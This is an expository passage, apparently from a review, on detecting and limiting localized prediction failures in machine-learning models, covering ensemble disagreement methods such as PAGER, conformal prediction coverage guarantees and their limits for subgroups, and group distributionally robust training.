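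Many detectors measure how much a prediction varies, for example between networks trained from different random starting points. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) showed that predictions can vary little and still be wrong, and added a second check. Its network predicts the value for an input x from a training example r and the difference x − r. Repeating this with different training examples gives several predictions, whose spread measures the uncertainty. The second check swaps the roles, so the network predicts the known value for r, starting from x. A large error suggests that x doesn't fit the patterns in the training data.

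Researchers tested PAGER on nine data sets after removing part of the range of true values from the training data. For predictions of how drugs bind to their targets, 9% to 10% of the predictions that PAGER rated as lower-risk had errors among the largest fifth. The figure was 17% for DEUP, an earlier detector, although DEUP did better on one of the other data sets. PAGER ranks predictions against others in the same batch, so it always rates some as risky, even if all are accurate. LLNL, a US national laboratory, reports that its scientists are beginning to use PAGER in large simulations, which use a faster model but run the full physics code for any time step where PAGER flags that model.

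More recently, Janssen and colleagues trained five copies of each of their networks and used disagreement between the copies as a warning of large errors. For two of the four designs, flagging fewer than 20% of the predictions caught more than 80% of the worst 1% of errors on every data set. This worked much less well for the other two designs. On one data set, the predictions from the five copies of LatentNeuralODE typically agreed to within about 2% but were wrong by a factor of about 80. All these tests used the same kind of data the networks were trained on.

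Disagreement between networks can be an even poorer guide to error on unfamiliar inputs. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to build groups of 100 networks that predict the energy of carbon crystals. For crystals stretched or compressed beyond the training data, the disagreement often levelled off or fell while the errors grew. For diamond, most of the correct energies were more than one standard deviation from the average prediction.

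Distance from the training data doesn't always work either, although it screened out the failed rollouts in the nuclear accident study. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) tested several warning signals on GEARS, a model that predicts how altering genes changes a cell's gene activity. Withholding the 20% of predictions with the largest predicted changes lowered the MAE by 19%, but choosing which predictions to withhold by Mahalanobis distance could make the MAE worse. However, withholding the largest predicted changes may hide the ones a biologist most wants to know about.

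### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a range of values with a guaranteed probability of containing the true value, called its coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version. Developers train a model on part of their data and calculate its absolute errors on n other cases, the calibration set. For 90% coverage, they take the k-th smallest of those errors, q, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. They then give every new prediction ŷ the range ŷ ± q. If the new cases come from the same source as the calibration set, the range has at least a 90% probability of containing the true value, no matter how good the model is.

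This guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is itself an average over inputs. Suppose the ranges cover only 50% of the true values in a subset that makes up 10% of the inputs. If they cover 94.4% of the rest, the overall coverage is still 90%:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% = 90%

Model B is a more extreme case. Calibrating it for 90% coverage gives a q of 0.1. The ranges then contain the true value for all 990 inputs that B predicts well and for none of the ten where it fails, so overall coverage is 99%, well above the target.

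No useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data, though this guarantee, called conditional coverage, would solve the problem. Barber and colleagues cite proofs that such a method would need ranges of infinite average width for almost every input that varies continuously. They also consider a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Ranges with 99.5% overall coverage meet this guarantee, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Those ranges may be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can make them much narrower without assumptions.

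Calibrating each group separately can guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance, but the number of cases is again a limit. With n calibration cases, even using the largest error as the margin guarantees coverage of only n/(n + 1), so a group needs at least nine cases for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems when forecasting test results and brain measurements for people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. In one collection of patients, ranges with a 90% target covered 82.5% of visits by people with more severe symptoms, and only 64% for those who also carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. The 82.5% comes from 40 visits, and ranges with a true coverage of 90% would cover that few about one time in ten. The pattern across groups is stronger evidence. Across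 two collections of patients, coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points below the target for groups at high genetic or clinical risk, but was on target on average for groups defined by age, sex, race or education.

Calibrating each group separately made coverage worse for some small groups. For people with two copies of APOE4, it fell from 87% to 56%. Zhong and colleagues got better results by enlarging the calibration sets with cross-validation, which reuses patients across several training rounds but calibrates only on errors for patients the model wasn't trained on. They also set a minimum width for every group's ranges. Coverage for people with more severe symptoms rose to 90%, but the ranges became about twice as wide. For those who also carried APOE4, coverage reached only 86%.

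The width of the range can also vary with the expected difficulty of each input. *Do Astronomical Foundation Models Know When They Will Fail?* (2026) tested this on networks that convert data on galaxies and other objects into lists of numbers. The task was to use an object's list from one survey to predict its list from another. A second model estimated each prediction's error in advance, and the range was wider where the estimated error was larger. For one pair of surveys, this raised coverage for the quarter of objects that looked hardest from 84.3% to 90.4%, with a target of 90%. For another pair, the estimates had almost no relation to the actual errors, and varying the width gave no consistent improvement.

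Even where the estimates were useful, some objects had large errors without any warning. The researchers call these "silent failures" and could not distinguish them from well-predicted objects by brightness, apparent size or distance from their nearest neighbours.

### Training for the worst group

Developers can also try to prevent localized failures by changing what training minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so the largest groups count most. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the highest average loss over a range of possible mixes of inputs. Group DRO, the version for known groups, minimizes max(L₁, L₂, …), where L₁ is the average loss in group 1. During training, it keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest losses. When the groups are unknown, developers can instead minimize CVaR, which protects every group above a chosen size. But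 CVaR also gives more weight to mislabeled training cases, because they tend to have large errors.

Reducing the worst group's error can raise the average error. Suppose the true value is 0 for 90% of inputs and 1 for the rest, and the model has no information that separates the two groups. Predicting 0 for every input gives the lowest MAE, 0.1, but the smaller group has an error of 1. Group DRO would predict 0.5 for every input, which halves the smaller group's error but raises the MAE to 0.5. If the inputs contained enough information to separate the groups, a model could predict both correctly and there would be no trade-off.

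Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) reported large gains for the worst-performing group in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. An ordinary network classified about 95% of all photographs correctly, but only about 41% of the photographs of blond men. With group DRO, accuracy on blond men rose to about 88%, while overall accuracy fell to about 92%.

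Group DRO gave this improvement only when the researchers also kept the network from fitting the training data too closely, for example by stopping training early. A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training case, which leaves no group with a high training loss for the method to reduce.

A milder option is to give difficult cases limited extra weight, as CliffLoss does for molecules at property cliffs and Glimmer does for low and high blood glucose. Even so, Glimmer sometimes raised the RMSE.

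Group DRO needs group labels for the training data, so it can't directly protect a group that nobody has identified. Choosing between trained models by worst-group accuracy also requires enough held-out cases from every group. If a rare group has only ten cases, one prediction changes the group's accuracy by ten percentage points.
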